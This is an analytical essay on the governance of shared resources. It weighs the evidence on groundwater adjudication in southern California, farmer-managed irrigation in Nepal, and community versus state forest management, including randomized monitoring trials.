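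The water associations of the two basins persuaded the state legislature to authorize a new kind of agency, and in 1959 voters created a replenishment district covering both basins. It taxes every acre-foot pumped and spends the money on water to refill the aquifers. The tax was $3.19 per acre-foot in the first year and $51 in 1990. *The Local Groundwater Economy in Los Angeles County, California* (Blomquist, 1994) reports that the district had a staff of three, because it hired other agencies to do most of the work. The county, for instance, spread the water over sandy ground where it could sink in.

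Engineers also built a barrier against the sea. They first injected fresh water into an abandoned well in Manhattan Beach, and the water rose in nearby wells. The state then paid for a mile-long trial, which began in 1953. By the early 1990s, 185 injection wells along two stretches of coast maintained an underground ridge of fresh water. The ridge keeps the ocean out even though the water level farther inland is below sea level, as it must be for fresh water to flow in from Central Basin.

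Both basins also depended on water from the San Gabriel Valley upstream, where users had done little to limit their pumping. After lawyers and engineers failed to settle the dispute, each side appointed a committee of laypeople. According to Porse, a water researcher at UCLA, the committees checked into a Long Beach hotel in 1963 and left four days later with an agreement. The agreement, which a court approved in 1965, guarantees the lower basins a share of the water. One of the main go-betweens managed water districts on both sides.

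The users stopped the collapse, but only after some lasting damage. The barrier trapped about 600,000 acre-feet of salt water on its inland side, which took up roughly a fifth of the basin's usable storage. Ostrom concluded that the program had met its physical aims but was economically "non-optimum", because pumpers still had too little reason to consider the costs they imposed on others.

### Eight basins, seven criteria

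Blomquist (1992), in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California*, judged eight basins on seven criteria: compliance, effectiveness, management costs, efficient water use, fair sharing of costs, fair sharing of pumping rights, and adaptability. Courts had fixed pumping rights in six of the basins. Orange County relied on a single water district and never fixed pumping rights. In the Mojave Desert, an attempt at adjudication failed.

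All seven managed basins had halted depletion, and none had ever needed to penalize a user for breaking the rules. Costs varied much more. The table gives Blomquist's estimates for 1985, in dollars per acre-foot.

| Basin | Who controls pumping | Management cost of groundwater | Average cost of all water used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | Court and watermaster | $3.50 | $184.65 |
| Chino | Court and watermaster | $15.00 | $192.46 |
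| San Fernando Valley | Court and watermaster | $15.23 | $228.73 |
| Main San Gabriel | Court and watermaster | $15.47 | $153.85 |
| Central | Court, watermaster and replenishment district | $73.77 | $224.85 |
| West | Court, watermaster and replenishment district | $77.40 | $235.71 |
| Orange County | One water district | $151.79 | $267.93 |

Blomquist calls preserving the basins an extraordinarily good bargain, because without them water would have cost about $740 per acre-foot. Imported water made up $240 of that, and the other $500 or so was the cost of building tanks and reservoirs to replace the storage that aquifers provide for free. He used the lowest estimates of storage costs he could find, but his conclusion still depends heavily on them, since imported water alone would have been slightly cheaper than Orange County's average.

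### One district in Orange County

Orange County is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that a basin needs several authorities, because a single district managed its recovery. The water district, founded in 1933, introduced a pump tax in 1953 and used the money to replenish the basin with Colorado River water. The average water level rose from 20 feet below sea level in 1956 to 24 feet above it in 1964. Salt water still entered the basin because the district had raised the water level mainly inland, so the district also built barriers. It supplied one of them with purified wastewater, which remains available in a drought.

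From 1968 the district could also set a target for what share of each large user's water should come from the ground. Users who exceeded it paid a surcharge, and the district could use the money to compensate those who pumped less at its request. This discouraged heavy pumping without assigning anyone a fixed right to pump.

The two water years to 1977 were among California's driest on record, imported water for refilling the aquifer ran out, and the basin's average water level fell to 6.3 feet below sea level. The next year pumping dropped by 23%, helped by a program that supplied imported water in place of groundwater. In wet years, including 1978 to 1980, the basin gained between 50,000 and 200,000 acre-feet annually. Much of this gain came from rain, but the district had built the ponds that captured it. Blomquist warned that a longer drought could still deplete the basin because nobody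 had capped pumping.

Orange County's high costs are weaker evidence for the alternative than they seem. Its managers spent almost twice as much per acre-foot pumped as those in West Basin, which also needed barriers against the sea, but this figure leaves out the imported water that West Basin's users bought to replace the groundwater they gave up. Averaged over all the water people used, Orange County's cost was only about 14% higher. The district also ran its own facilities rather than hiring other agencies, so even this difference may have little to do with pumping rights.

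Within the basin, then, one agency did about as well at stopping depletion as a more complicated arrangement did next door. Orange County was only partly centralized, however. The district was local, and it had to sue upstream users of the Santa Ana River to secure its supply. A 1969 judgment guaranteed it an average of 42,000 acre-feet a year. It also bought water from the same regional wholesaler as West Basin. The evidence therefore supports polycentric governance more strongly between basins than within one. Since none of Blomquist's basins was under direct state control, his comparison can't show whether a state agency would have done worse.

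### Courts, imports and money

West Basin's users negotiated well, but they had a great deal of help from the state, which investigated their aquifer, monitored their pumping, passed the laws they asked for and paid for the trial barrier. When they first cut their pumping, a judge could have ordered a much larger cut, as one would expect from Mansbridge's account of the state's role.

Imported water may have mattered even more. In 1990 West Basin's users pumped 46,344 acre-feet, almost the same as in 1933, but their total water use had increased nearly fivefold. Imports covered almost all of the increase. The aquifer recovered partly because the region could draw on water from the Colorado River and northern California, so a full assessment would have to include the effects on those places. Porse agrees that imports made it easier to reach agreements, because users could set looser limits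 on pumping.

However, imported water alone did not save the aquifers. According to Blomquist, it reached five of the six adjudicated basins at least a decade before the limits on pumping, and users kept increasing their pumping until the limits took effect.

The Mojave is a useful check on these explanations because its users had the same state laws and courts, and many of the same water lawyers. In the 1960s their water agency secured an entitlement to 50,800 acre-feet a year from northern California. It then asked a court to set everyone's water rights, and came close to getting the signatures it needed. But the proposed rights exceeded the available water even on optimistic assumptions, and small pumpers downstream thought the deal favored ranchers upstream. They organized, helped remove supporters of the lawsuit from the agency's board, and won a majority. In December 1974 the board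 voted six to five to drop the case. By the time the court dismissed it in 1976, it had cost the parties about $1 million.

So courts and a right to imported water were not enough. Money may partly explain why the Mojave failed where Los Angeles succeeded. Mojave residents paid taxes towards the aqueduct for decades, but the agency never found a way to pay for regular deliveries. In 1988 it withdrew a proposed $70 million pipeline bond after opponents objected that many residents were retired and on fixed incomes. Los Angeles had a much larger tax base. With only one failure to study, it is hard to separate the effects of poverty from those of mistrust and a badly designed deal.

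The Los Angeles basins are also unusual in California for limiting pumping. *How Transaction Costs Obstruct Collective Action* (2018) examined all 445 of the state's groundwater basins and found that 309 had no constraints on pumping. Adjudication can also be incomplete. CEnREP's *Collective Management of Groundwater* (2018) describes an adjudication in Monterey that covered only a small fraction of the basin because other users would not accept limits.

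### Who and what the settlements left out

The Los Angeles settlements divided water among people who already pumped it. Porse points out that they set aside nothing for fish or other environmental uses, and that the adjudications did not deal with water quality. A stream could dry up without anyone breaking the rules, and underground plumes of pollution now affect how watermasters run the basins. A rising water table is therefore a narrow measure of success.

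Small pumpers often gave up their wells rather than pay lawyers to defend a few acre-feet. A second lawsuit in West Basin named 120 more pumpers, most of them small, and by 1963 only twelve were still active. Blomquist thought the courts could have spared such users with almost no effect on the aquifer, and later settlements did exempt the smallest. Some small pumpers were farmers who would have sold their land to developers anyway. Even in Orange County, where nobody had to defend a right in court, the number pumping 25 acre-feet a year or less fell from 780 in 1970 to 250 in 1985. These users got no payment when they stopped, because they had no right they could sell.

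Porse, Pincetl and colleagues (2015) found in *Pumping for the masses* that larger users hold a growing share of the pumping rights in southern Los Angeles County, and that public bodies increasingly own or regulate those rights. This may make planning easier, but it also means authority over the water is less dispersed than one might assume from the long list of rights holders.

### Comparisons beyond Los Angeles

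*Comparative Analysis of Institutions to Govern the Groundwater Commons in California* (Langridge and Ansell, 2018) compares two coastal farming areas that rely mostly on local water. In Santa Paula, a 1996 judgment divided up the groundwater and left three parties in charge: an association of pumpers, the city of Ventura and a regional water district. In Pajaro Valley, the legislature created a public agency in 1984. Local voters and governments choose its seven board members.

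Neither arrangement solved the problem. Santa Paula's users stayed within their limits, but the water table has gradually declined since the mid-1990s. Pajaro Valley's agency worked with a nearby city to supply farmers with recycled water, which replaced more than a fifth of pumping near the coast. Seawater intrusion slowed but did not stop, and users still pumped more water than natural recharge supplied.

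Langridge and Ansell argue that fixed rights made Santa Paula more insular. Its three managers had a defined amount of water to divide and little reason to work with anyone else, while Pajaro Valley's agency sought grants and partners. Adjudication may therefore give a basin more decision-makers but weaken its ties to other authorities. West Basin's users, by contrast, sought out their neighbors while their lawsuit was still going on. They may have had no choice, since nearly all their fresh water came from the neighboring basin. Pajaro Valley also began in worse condition than Santa Paula, so the difference in their outcomes can't be attributed to the two arrangements alone.

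A comparison with state control has to come from abroad. *The scope for collective action in a large groundwater basin* (Skurray, 2015) examines the Gnangara system in Western Australia, which covers about 2,200 square kilometers. The state water department runs it by what Skurray calls "command and control". Langridge and Ansell report that he found better compliance in Central Basin than in Gnangara. That counts in favor of the Californian approach, but Gnangara is about three times as large and has suffered from declining rainfall as well as overpumping. The comparison can't show how Central Basin would have fared under the same conditions, or without its imported water.

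Tokyo's experience suggests that centralized regulation can also work. Heavy pumping had made parts of the city sink, but government restrictions and subsidized surface water for industry largely stopped the sinking. In *Groundwater management*, Endo (2015) compared Tokyo's system with Orange County's and, according to Langridge and Ansell, found advantages and disadvantages in both. Users in both places had another source of water, so it is again hard to say how much the form of governance mattered.

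### The basins since the early 1990s

The old settlements have proved durable, but some of their rules suit a time when imported water was more dependable. In an undated analysis, UCLA counted more than 300 holders of pumping rights in Los Angeles County's seven adjudicated basins. According to the analysis, the system has adapted well so far, but the rights limit how much water users can store for droughts, and communities with few rights will find it harder to rely on local supplies. Courts amended the Central Basin judgment in 2013 and the West Basin judgment in 2014 to allow more storage. Orange County increasingly recycles wastewater, and its plant has been able to purify 130 million gallons a day since 2023. Adjudicated basins are exempt from the main planning requirements of California's 2014 groundwater law.

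In 1990, the city of Barstow and a water company sued upstream water users in the Mojave. The water agency that had dropped its own adjudication case 16 years earlier asked the court to include downstream pumpers too. The court entered a judgment in 1996. Four years later, the California Supreme Court left the settlement in place for those who had agreed to it, but ruled that the trial court could not override the older rights of landowners who had refused.

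This may explain why Langridge and Ansell say that seven of Blomquist's eight basins used adjudication, although his book describes the Mojave attempt as a failure. In a study that ended in 1992, the Mojave would be evidence against local self-governance. A study that began in 1996 might miss the 20 years of overpumping after the first attempt collapsed.

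## Farmer-run and agency-run irrigation in Nepal

Unlike Blomquist's California basins, Nepal's irrigation canals allow a comparison between management by users and by a state agency. Farmers have run some canals for centuries, and since the 1950s the government has built others, many of which its irrigation department manages. Researchers have measured both kinds in the same way, which makes this the cleanest large comparison of the two forms of management.

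### Building the database

In 1989 USAID, the American aid agency, paid for Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues to evaluate Nepal's decentralization program. Ostrom recalls in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* that the program was among the most centralized decentralization programs in the world, and that the team doubted a review would help. Farmers already controlled many of the canals, so the team decided to compare those with the canals the government ran.

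The researchers began by coding 135 existing case studies on a standard form. The studies had focused on different things, so the forms had many gaps. John Ambler of the Ford Foundation also pointed out that farmer-run systems tend to be small, so their apparent advantage might have come from their size. The foundation paid for visits to 80 systems, where the team filled gaps and checked its earlier coding. The team also added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones so that it could compare more medium-sized systems of both kinds. By 2000 it had analyzed 231 systems, 183 run by farmers and 48 by the agency.

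On average, farmer-run systems were in better physical condition for their type of construction, more of the water that entered the canal reached the far end, and farmers grew more crops a year on the same land. Ostrom reports that the advantage remained after the researchers controlled for size, slope and other physical features. Regmi (2008), in *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, describes similar results from Wai Fung Lam's 1998 book on the database. Farmer-run systems scored significantly higher on all three of Lam's indexes, which combined many variables to measure physical condition, water delivery and agricultural productivity. Farmers in these systems also trusted one another nearly twice as much as farmers in agency-run ones.

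The gap was widest at the tail of the canal, the end farthest from the river, where 53% of farmer-run systems delivered adequate water predictably, compared with 11% of agency-run ones. The 11% is only about five of the 48 agency-run systems, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. If those 48 had been a random sample, the true share of agency-run systems would very probably have been below a quarter.

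### Why a better dam can hurt the tail

Most agency-run systems had better equipment, including steel gates and cement-lined canals. Many farmers diverted rivers with mud and wood dams that they often had to rebuild. Yet systems with permanent headworks (the structures that divert a river into a canal) performed worse than systems without them.

Suppose ten farmers have land near the canal's intake and ten at its tail. Rebuilding the dam each spring takes 400 days of work, and the farmers near the intake can spare 250 at most. Nobody gets any water unless the tail farmers supply the other 150, so they can demand a fair share in return for their work. Then a donor pays for a concrete dam that needs only 50 days of upkeep a year. The farmers near the intake no longer need the tail farmers' labor, so they can soak their own fields before letting any water past.

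The concrete dam saves 350 days of work a year, so the village as a whole could still be better off. But the old agreement about water depended on the old dam, and somebody has to negotiate a new one. Ostrom and Gardner (1993) showed in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* how this kind of bargaining can benefit both ends of a canal. Water fees could give the tail farmers some power again if the money paid for their own canal's upkeep. In Nepal, according to Ostrom, officials didn't collect fees uniformly or spend them on the system they came from.

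Lined canals, by contrast, were associated with good performance. Lining helps more of the water reach the tail end of the canal, so the problem with permanent headworks can't simply be that modern engineering is unsuited to Nepal.

The statistics alone can't establish the mechanism, because permanent headworks and agency management usually came together. At Chiregad, in western Nepal, five farmer-run systems had supplied five villages with adequate water. A USAID project replaced them with one system that had permanent headworks and a lined canal, and afterwards only three of the villages received water consistently. But the irrigation department had also appointed a new users' committee that included none of the old water managers. Because the villages lost both their old dams and their organization, we can't tell from this case which loss did more damage.

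*Rules and collective action* (Bastakoti and Shivakoti, 2011) found that outside officials made most of the rules in agency-run systems, and that farmers enforced their own rules more strongly. Regmi explains that officials with small budgets and few staff tend to write one simple rule for everyone and then neglect to enforce it. When the rule doesn't suit their crops, farmers break it and sometimes damage the canal. *Institutional opportunities and constraints in the performance of farmer-managed irrigation systems* (Shivakoti, Ostrom and colleagues, 2000) found that farmer-run systems with effective fines, social sanctions and local monitors had more trust and better irrigation than other farmer-run systems.

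### Nineteen canals with help

If permanent structures can weaken a farmers' organization, aid donors might do better to improve the structures and strengthen the organization at the same time. A project in the Indrawati River basin tried this in the 1980s. It improved the canals and also helped farmers organize to run and maintain them, according to the SES Library, an online collection of case studies.

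The project's staff chose 19 farmer-run systems from an inventory of 119, favoring those where better canals could water more land or support more crops. Lam and Ostrom (2010) compared the systems across 1985, 1991 and 1999. Early gains were widespread, but many systems did not sustain them.

Lam and Ostrom used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to find out what the lasting successes had in common. They examined five conditions: continued help with infrastructure, formal rules, fines, steady leadership and collective maintenance. More than one combination of these conditions was associated with lasting improvement, and better structures alone were not enough.

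Five conditions can combine in 32 ways, so 19 systems leave at least 13 combinations with no example. The farmers' organizations may also have lasted because the systems were promising to begin with. The staff had picked canals with room to improve, and the same help might have achieved less in the other 100.

Other donors had less consistent results. *An Institutional Analysis of the Effects* (Joshi, Ostrom and colleagues, 1998), a study of different kinds of assistance, noted that projects with similar aims had very different effects on farmer-run systems.

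### Could the choice of sites explain the gap?

The 231 systems are not a random sample. Many of the first case studies came from Prachanda Pradhan and Robert Yoder, whose research had helped show how well farmers could manage irrigation. If they preferred to study impressive canals, the data would overstate how well farmer-run systems perform. Ostrom found that adding new systems strengthened the earlier results, which is reassuring, although her team also chose the new systems.

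Survival could create a similar bias. When a farmer-run canal fails completely, the villagers may abandon it, leaving nothing for a researcher to study ten years later. An agency-run canal can stay on the government's books however badly it works. The database would then omit the worst farmer-run systems but include the worst agency-run ones.

This bias could account for the whole gap only if nearly four-fifths of farmer-run systems had disappeared before anyone could count them, and no agency-run ones had. If a share *c* of all farmer-run systems had vanished, the share of the original systems that served the tail well would be 53% × (1 − *c*), which falls to 11% only when *c* is about 79%. A loss that large seems unlikely, although a smaller one would still narrow the gap.

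Differences between rivers are harder to rule out. Regmi studied farmer-run systems in Chitwan, in Nepal's southern lowlands. Some drew on gentle rivers that flow from east to west all year, and others on steep, seasonal rivers that flow from north to south and often change course. All the systems on the gentle rivers could take water for most of the year, but only one in four of those on the steep rivers could. The systems on the gentle rivers also had better infrastructure and grew more. Yet farmers on the steep rivers followed their rules more closely, so judging governance by the harvest would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

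The same thing could happen when comparing farmer-run with agency-run systems. Engineers may have built on rivers that farmers couldn't manage, and controls for slope and size don't fully capture how a river behaves. Such differences could explain some of the farmers' advantage, but the advantage is so large that I don't expect them to explain all of it.

### Thirty years later

The comparison of the 231 systems covers roughly one moment, so it provides little evidence about resilience. For his 2014 doctoral thesis, *A theory of sustained cooperation with evidence from irrigation institutions in Nepal*, Atul Pokharel revisited 233 of the canals in Ostrom's database between 16 and 37 years after the original studies. He added 39 randomly selected cases and analyzed 827 interviews with canal users.

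*Achieving long-term success in irrigation commons* (Frey and Pokharel, 2026) examined the 218 systems with the most complete data and found that 88% were still in use in 2013. This survival rate is impressive because, in the intervening decades, Nepal had a civil war and abolished its monarchy, and many workers left the country or moved to cities. But the study covers community-based systems, so it can't show whether agency-run canals would have lasted as well.

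| Share of systems with | Original studies | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate water at the tail | 40% | 69% |
| Predictable water at the tail | 80% | 81% |
| Fair distribution of water at the tail | 72% | 68% |
| A deteriorating canal | 32% | 71% |
| Deteriorating headworks | 28% | 56% |

More tail farmers had enough water even though more of the canals were deteriorating, possibly because people needed less of it. Frey and Pokharel found that adequate supply was associated with falling water use, and a village whose young people have left may plant fewer crops that need a lot of water. Small changes in the table mean little, because the 2013 figures cover all 218 systems, including about 26 that were no longer in use, and the researchers estimated some missing values.

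They then tested whether the old data could predict what happened later. Canals were more likely to survive if users had considered the rules fair, an outside body had given assistance, and farmers had places to meet and exchange information. These factors predicted survival but were not shown to cause it, and the test was small. The researchers set aside a tenth of the systems, or about 22, to check their models. At the overall failure rate, only two or three of those would have failed.

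Pokharel's interviews suggest why fairness might matter. In *Beyond Collective Action Problems* (2024), he argues that the longer people cooperate, the more they notice how far an arrangement has drifted from the fairness they were first promised. Strict enforcement may not solve this. *Flexible Governance and Perceived Fairness* (Pokharel 2016) reports that many of the lasting successes enforced their rules flexibly, and that whether this helped seemed to depend on how fair users thought the rules were. For example, excusing a widow from a day's digging could strengthen a fair arrangement, but excusing the headman's cousin could weaken one that people already resented.

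The 2013 survey was too early to show how the canals fared after the 2015 earthquake or under that year's constitution, which gave new provincial and local governments a role in irrigation.

### Who does the work and who gets the water

Migration directly strains irrigation systems that depend on their users' labor. Meinzen-Dick, Pradhan and Zhang (2022), in *Migration and Gender Dynamics of Irrigation Governance in Nepal*, found that irrigation systems were adapting to the departure of men, and that labor shortages had caused relatively little deterioration or idle land. Machines had replaced some of the men's work, but steep land and tiny plots limited their use. Much of the burden fell on women, who decided for themselves whether and how to deal with the users' associations. A canal can therefore stay in good condition through a shock because some of its users are working much harder.

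Access to water is also unequal. *Property Rights or Property Wrong* (Pariyar 2010) compared a farmer-run, an agency-run and a jointly managed system in Nepal's middle hills, using households' own assessments of their access. Farmers at the tail end of the canals, small farmers, households headed by women and Dalits (people whom the caste system ranks lowest) tended to have weaker access. Farmers in the farmer-run system had significantly better access than those in the other two. Because the study covered only one system of each kind, the difference may be due as much to location as to the type of management.

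### One center or several?

A village that runs its own canal is a single center of authority, like the village with its own forest. The gap between 53% and 11% is therefore evidence for community management over centralized governance, but not for polycentric governance.

Some later findings bear more directly on polycentric governance. In Frey and Pokharel's models, outside assistance best predicted adequate water at the tail end of the canal three decades later, followed by having a leader who reported to a higher authority. Villages with outside ties may do better than isolated ones. But agencies may prefer to help farmers who are already well organized, and paying for a canal lining does not make a donor a second rule-maker.

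Fanaian, KC and Kaini argue on a development research blog, using evidence from western Nepal, that traditional and modern irrigation governance can work together. But *Integrated assessment of irrigation and agriculture management challenges in Nepal* (2024) examined three large schemes and found that problems between users' associations and government irrigation offices were a major barrier to farming. These problems arose partly because too little water reached the canals. A better agreement between the two bodies could change how that water is shared but would not increase the supply.

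## Community, local and state control of forests

Researchers can use satellite images to measure how much forest remains without relying on reports from the village or ministry that manages it, so they can judge forest management more independently than canal management. They have compared forests across many countries, matched similar places within a country, and run randomized trials. Each of these designs gives stronger evidence than the one before it but answers a narrower question.

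### Comparisons across countries

The International Forestry Resources and Institutions program, which Elinor Ostrom helped found in 1992, measures forests and interviews their users in the same way in every country. *Parks, People, and Forest Protection* (Hayes, 2006) used its data to compare 76 forests in legally protected areas with 87 under other public, private or communal arrangements. Foresters rated the density of the vegetation on a five-point scale, and the two groups had almost the same ratings. That doesn't prove that parks have no effect, because governments may have put some parks where forests were in most danger and others in remote places where nobody wanted the land.

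Chhatre and Agrawal (2009), in *Trade-offs and synergies between carbon storage and livelihood benefits from forest commons*, studied 80 shared forests in ten countries, using data from the same program. They estimated stored carbon from the total cross-sectional area of tree trunks per hectare, and scored each forest by how much of their firewood, fodder, green fertilizer and timber people got from it. The two measures were unrelated, so a forest could store a lot of carbon and still supply its users.

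Where users could make their own rules, a forest was about 22 percentage points more likely to be above average on both measures, and about 22 points less likely to be below average on both. These results were only just statistically significant. Larger forests also did better on both measures, and the evidence for this was stronger. Ownership was associated with a trade-off between carbon and use. A forest on government land was 41 points more likely to combine little carbon with heavy use, and 46 points less likely to combine a lot of carbon with light use. Chhatre and Agrawal suggest that people take what they can when their rights are insecure and save more when they own the forest.

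Later studies also support user participation. Persha, Agrawal and Chhatre, in *Social and Ecological Synergy*, found it strongly associated with joint gains for biodiversity and livelihoods at 84 sites in East Africa and South Asia. *Community forest governance and synergies among carbon, biodiversity and livelihoods* examined 314 forests in 15 countries and again found local rule-making important.

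The comparison least favorable to the state is also the least reliable. *Community managed forests and forest protected areas* (Porter-Bolland, Ellis and colleagues, 2011) collected 73 cases from 27 published articles. The 40 protected areas lost an average of 1.47% of their forest a year, and the 33 community forests lost 0.24%. Chance would produce a difference this strong about 8% of the time, so the result met the study's 10% threshold for significance but not the usual 5%.

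A few extreme cases account for much of the gap. Two of the three worst results for protected areas come from the same Costa Rican park and include land outside it. Without them, the average loss in protected areas would be about 0.86% a year. Fourteen of the 33 community forests come from one article on Colombia. The categories also overlap, since the protected areas include communally owned land around a Mexican reserve.

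Remoteness may matter more than either type of management. A qualitative comparative analysis by Porter-Bolland and colleagues accounted for 18 of the protected areas that kept their forest, and 14 of those were remote. The evaluation organization 3ie has low confidence in their review.

All these studies compare owners, managers or degrees of local control. Chhatre and Agrawal came closest to measuring polycentric governance, because they recorded ownership and rule-making separately, so their data could show a village making the rules for a forest that the state owned. But they recorded each as a yes or no, which can't show whether the village and the state dealt with each other.

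### Two sides of a boundary in the Himalaya

In the mountains of what is now Uttarakhand, in northern India, state forests and village forests often lie side by side. The colonial government claimed large areas of forest between 1890 and 1920. From 1930, villagers could ask to manage some of the remaining forest through an elected council. These councils make harvesting rules, fine offenders and usually hire a watchman.

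Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta (2005), in *Does Decentralization Work?*, compared strips of land on opposite sides of the boundaries between state and council forests. Each strip was 50 meters wide and 75 meters from the boundary, so opposite strips were almost equally far from roads and villages. They estimated crown cover, the share of the ground under tree crowns, from a 1998 satellite image.

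State forests did better in the unadjusted comparison, but their advantage was no longer detectable after adjustment for other differences between the forests. The largest difference was that officials had drawn the boundaries so that state forests got more of the north-facing slopes, where the soil is damper and the forest naturally denser.

| Difference in crown cover, in percentage points | Broadleaved forest | Pine forest |
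|---|---|---|
| Council minus state, before adjustment | −5.4 | −5.3 |
| Council minus state, after adjustment | +1.2 (not significant) | −2.4 (not significant) |
| Council minus unmanaged village land, after adjustment | +11.9 | +2.4 (not significant) |

The last row compares council forests with land in the same villages that nobody managed. Councils made a large difference in broadleaved forests, which supply fodder and leaf manure and, villagers believe, keep springs flowing. They made no clear difference in pine forests, whose main product is timber that villagers need permission to cut. Councils seem to help most when their members have a reason to want the trees.

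Somanathan and colleagues did not find that council forests were denser where there was more state forest nearby to cut, or that state forests were thinner near council forests. Both patterns would be expected if villagers spared their own forest by cutting the state's, as forest officials sometimes argue they do.

State forests cost much more to manage than council forests. In 2002–03 the state spent 862 rupees per hectare on its forests, while council forests cost 65 rupees, including the government's spending on them. This thirteenfold gap may be unusually wide, because state spending had risen sharply from 403 rupees in 1995–96, adjusted for inflation. That earlier figure is about six times what council forests cost in 2002–03. The version of the study published in 2009 gives the state's cost as at least seven times the councils'. These figures exclude the time council members spend in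 meetings, though they meet at most once a month.

This is strong evidence that local control can match state control for much less money. It is weaker evidence about polycentric governance, because the study didn't compare councils by how closely they worked with other authorities. The councils were also never wholly independent, since they had to go to the government or the courts to collect a fine from someone who refused to pay, and an official controlled their bank accounts. In 2001 the government gave forest officials more power over the councils. A single image from 1998 also can't show how either kind of forest recovered from a shock.

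### Nepal's community forests

Nepal has handed day-to-day management of about a quarter of its forests to local user groups. *Reductions in deforestation and poverty from decentralized forest management in Nepal* (Oldekop, Sims and colleagues, 2019) combined records of more than 18,000 community forests with satellite images and census data. It compared changes from 2000 to 2012 in subdistricts that had community forests with changes in subdistricts that had none but were otherwise similar at the start.

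Community management reduced deforestation by 37% and poverty by 4.3% relative to what would have happened without it, according to the University of Manchester's *Community forest management simultaneously reduces poverty and deforestation in Nepal*. In a typical small area, it saved 1.7 hectares of forest and lifted 14 households out of poverty. By these figures, each area would otherwise have lost only about 4.6 hectares in 12 years, so the saving per area was small, although such savings add up across a country. Larger and older community forests had bigger effects, while those in poor areas did less to slow deforestation.

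A different comparison group gives a less favorable result. Economic Development & Institutions' *Community Forestry Management* (2021) cites a study by Bluffstone and colleagues that matched forests under official user groups with forests that villagers managed informally. The forests under official groups stored no more carbon. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from villagers looking after a forest, whether or not the government has registered them. Carbon is also only one measure. *The effects of the Nepal community forestry program on biodiversity conservation* (Luintel, Bluffstone and Scheller, 2018) matched plots inside and outside the program, from a random sample of 620 plots, and found greater biodiversity inside it.

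The Nepalese studies test whether handing forests to users helps and whether registering the users adds anything, but not whether user groups do better when they can turn to several other authorities. Matching also can't fully account for villages that were better organized before they joined.

### Randomized trials of monitoring

Random assignment deals with that problem. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues coordinated trials in six countries. They randomly chose 400 communities to begin monitoring a shared resource and compared them with 347 others. Trained, paid local monitors inspected the resource and reported to residents and, in most places, to whoever managed it.

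Outsiders could usually get communities to start monitoring. In five countries, at least 80% of the chosen communities monitored in every quarter of the year. The exception was Brazil, where *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were less likely to start monitoring if it was hard for their leaders or residents to coordinate.

Across the six countries, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased people's knowledge and satisfaction. A policy brief by Purohit reports that the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. But monitoring did not consistently make people more willing to protect the resource, since willingness rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. The three forest trials had very different results.

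| Country | Monitored communities | Comparison communities | Main threat | Effect on forest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 60 | 60 | Residents | None found |
| Uganda | 60 | 50 | Residents | None found overall, but more loss in unmonitored areas |
| Peru | 39 | 37 | Outsiders | Less loss |

Monitoring may work better when the people damaging the forest are outsiders, because residents then gain from stopping them. This is a guess, since the evidence covers only three countries. *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia* (Christensen, Hartman and Samii, 2021) found that households did not want more conservation, so giving them more say over the forest did not reduce its use.

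The Ugandan result shows how a scheme can appear to succeed when it has only moved the damage. Suppose a forest would lose 10 hectares in each half without patrols. Monitors then patrol one half, where the loss falls to 6 hectares, but the loss in the other half rises to 14. Measuring only the patrolled half would show a 40% improvement, although the forest still lost 20 hectares. Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, looked at both the patrolled and unpatrolled parts of the forest. In a University of Exeter statement (2021), Eisenbarth suggested that making patrols less predictable might help if people were moving to avoid punishment.

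These effects are modest, whereas the case studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed showed a very strong link between accountable monitors and success. Communities that set up their own monitoring probably have other strengths too. The trials may also understate what monitoring can do, since they lasted about a year and added information rather than new penalties. The trials tested only one part of community management and did not compare it with state control or polycentric governance.

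### Elite capture, and a second authority

Community control of a forest can mean control by a few people. In Ethiopia's Adaba-Dodola forest, user groups of up to 30 households have exclusive rights to blocks of up to 360 hectares, and they patrol to keep everyone else out. Each group has a five-member committee, which local elites usually dominate. Nearly 70% of the groups had no internal committee to monitor their leaders. Earlier researchers had documented elite capture in the area, which can include leaders selling forest products on the side or diverting the group's income.

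Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues (2023), in *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management*, randomly assigned groups to different ways of holding their leaders to account. In one set of groups, members received training in monitoring and could vote out a leader who did badly. In two other sets, government officials increased their monitoring. They removed the worst leaders in one set, after which members elected new ones, and gave the best leaders in the other a solar panel worth $60. A fourth set carried on as before.

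Monitoring by members had no effect on the forest, but monitoring by officials improved it on measures that included young marketable trees, stumps and signs of charcoal burning. Leaders worked harder to protect the forest, and members then did more too. One plausible explanation for the difference is that some members don't dare to confront a powerful neighbor, even with a secret ballot.

Of the forest studies here, this experiment comes closest to testing polycentric governance. It added a second authority to an existing community regime, and the community kept its rights to the forest. But the agency had more power than the community. It could dismiss a leader and, under its contract with each group, take back the forest if the group exceeded its allowed harvest by more than 10%. The result therefore supports co-management with a strong government partner, but it doesn't show what a federation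 of user groups or an independent court would have achieved.

Greater accountability does not always protect forests. In Liberia, chiefs said monitoring had made them more accountable, but it did not save any forest. Christensen and colleagues concluded that conservation there probably requires paying people to use the forest less. *Improving conservation payments* (Christensen, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) warns that local elites may capture such payments and that some money may go to communities that would have kept their forest anyway. A new program in Liberia is testing better targeting and stronger accountability.

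People excluded locally may do better with a voice at a higher level. *Can indigenous political representation improve forest conservation?* compares Indian villages with and without seats reserved for indigenous representatives. From 2009 to 2019, forest cover was more likely to grow where the reserved seats were only in the state assembly, and less likely to grow where they were only on village councils. This is an association, but it fits the argument that several levels of government give people more ways to contest a local decision.

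### Passing decisions down to governments

Local and regional governments have different incentives from forest users, because they may want mines, roads and taxes more than firewood. In *Decentralizing the Development-Conservation Trade-off*, Chiplunkar and Das (2023) studied what happened when India gave state governments more power to approve the clearing of forest for development. Applying to a state government cost about 11% less, which brought in more projects of lower quality. The states became stricter in response, but deforestation still increased, with little economic development. This is evidence against one kind of decentralization, but it is only weak evidence about polycentric governance, because Chiplunkar and Das did not examine whether the states coordinated with anyone.

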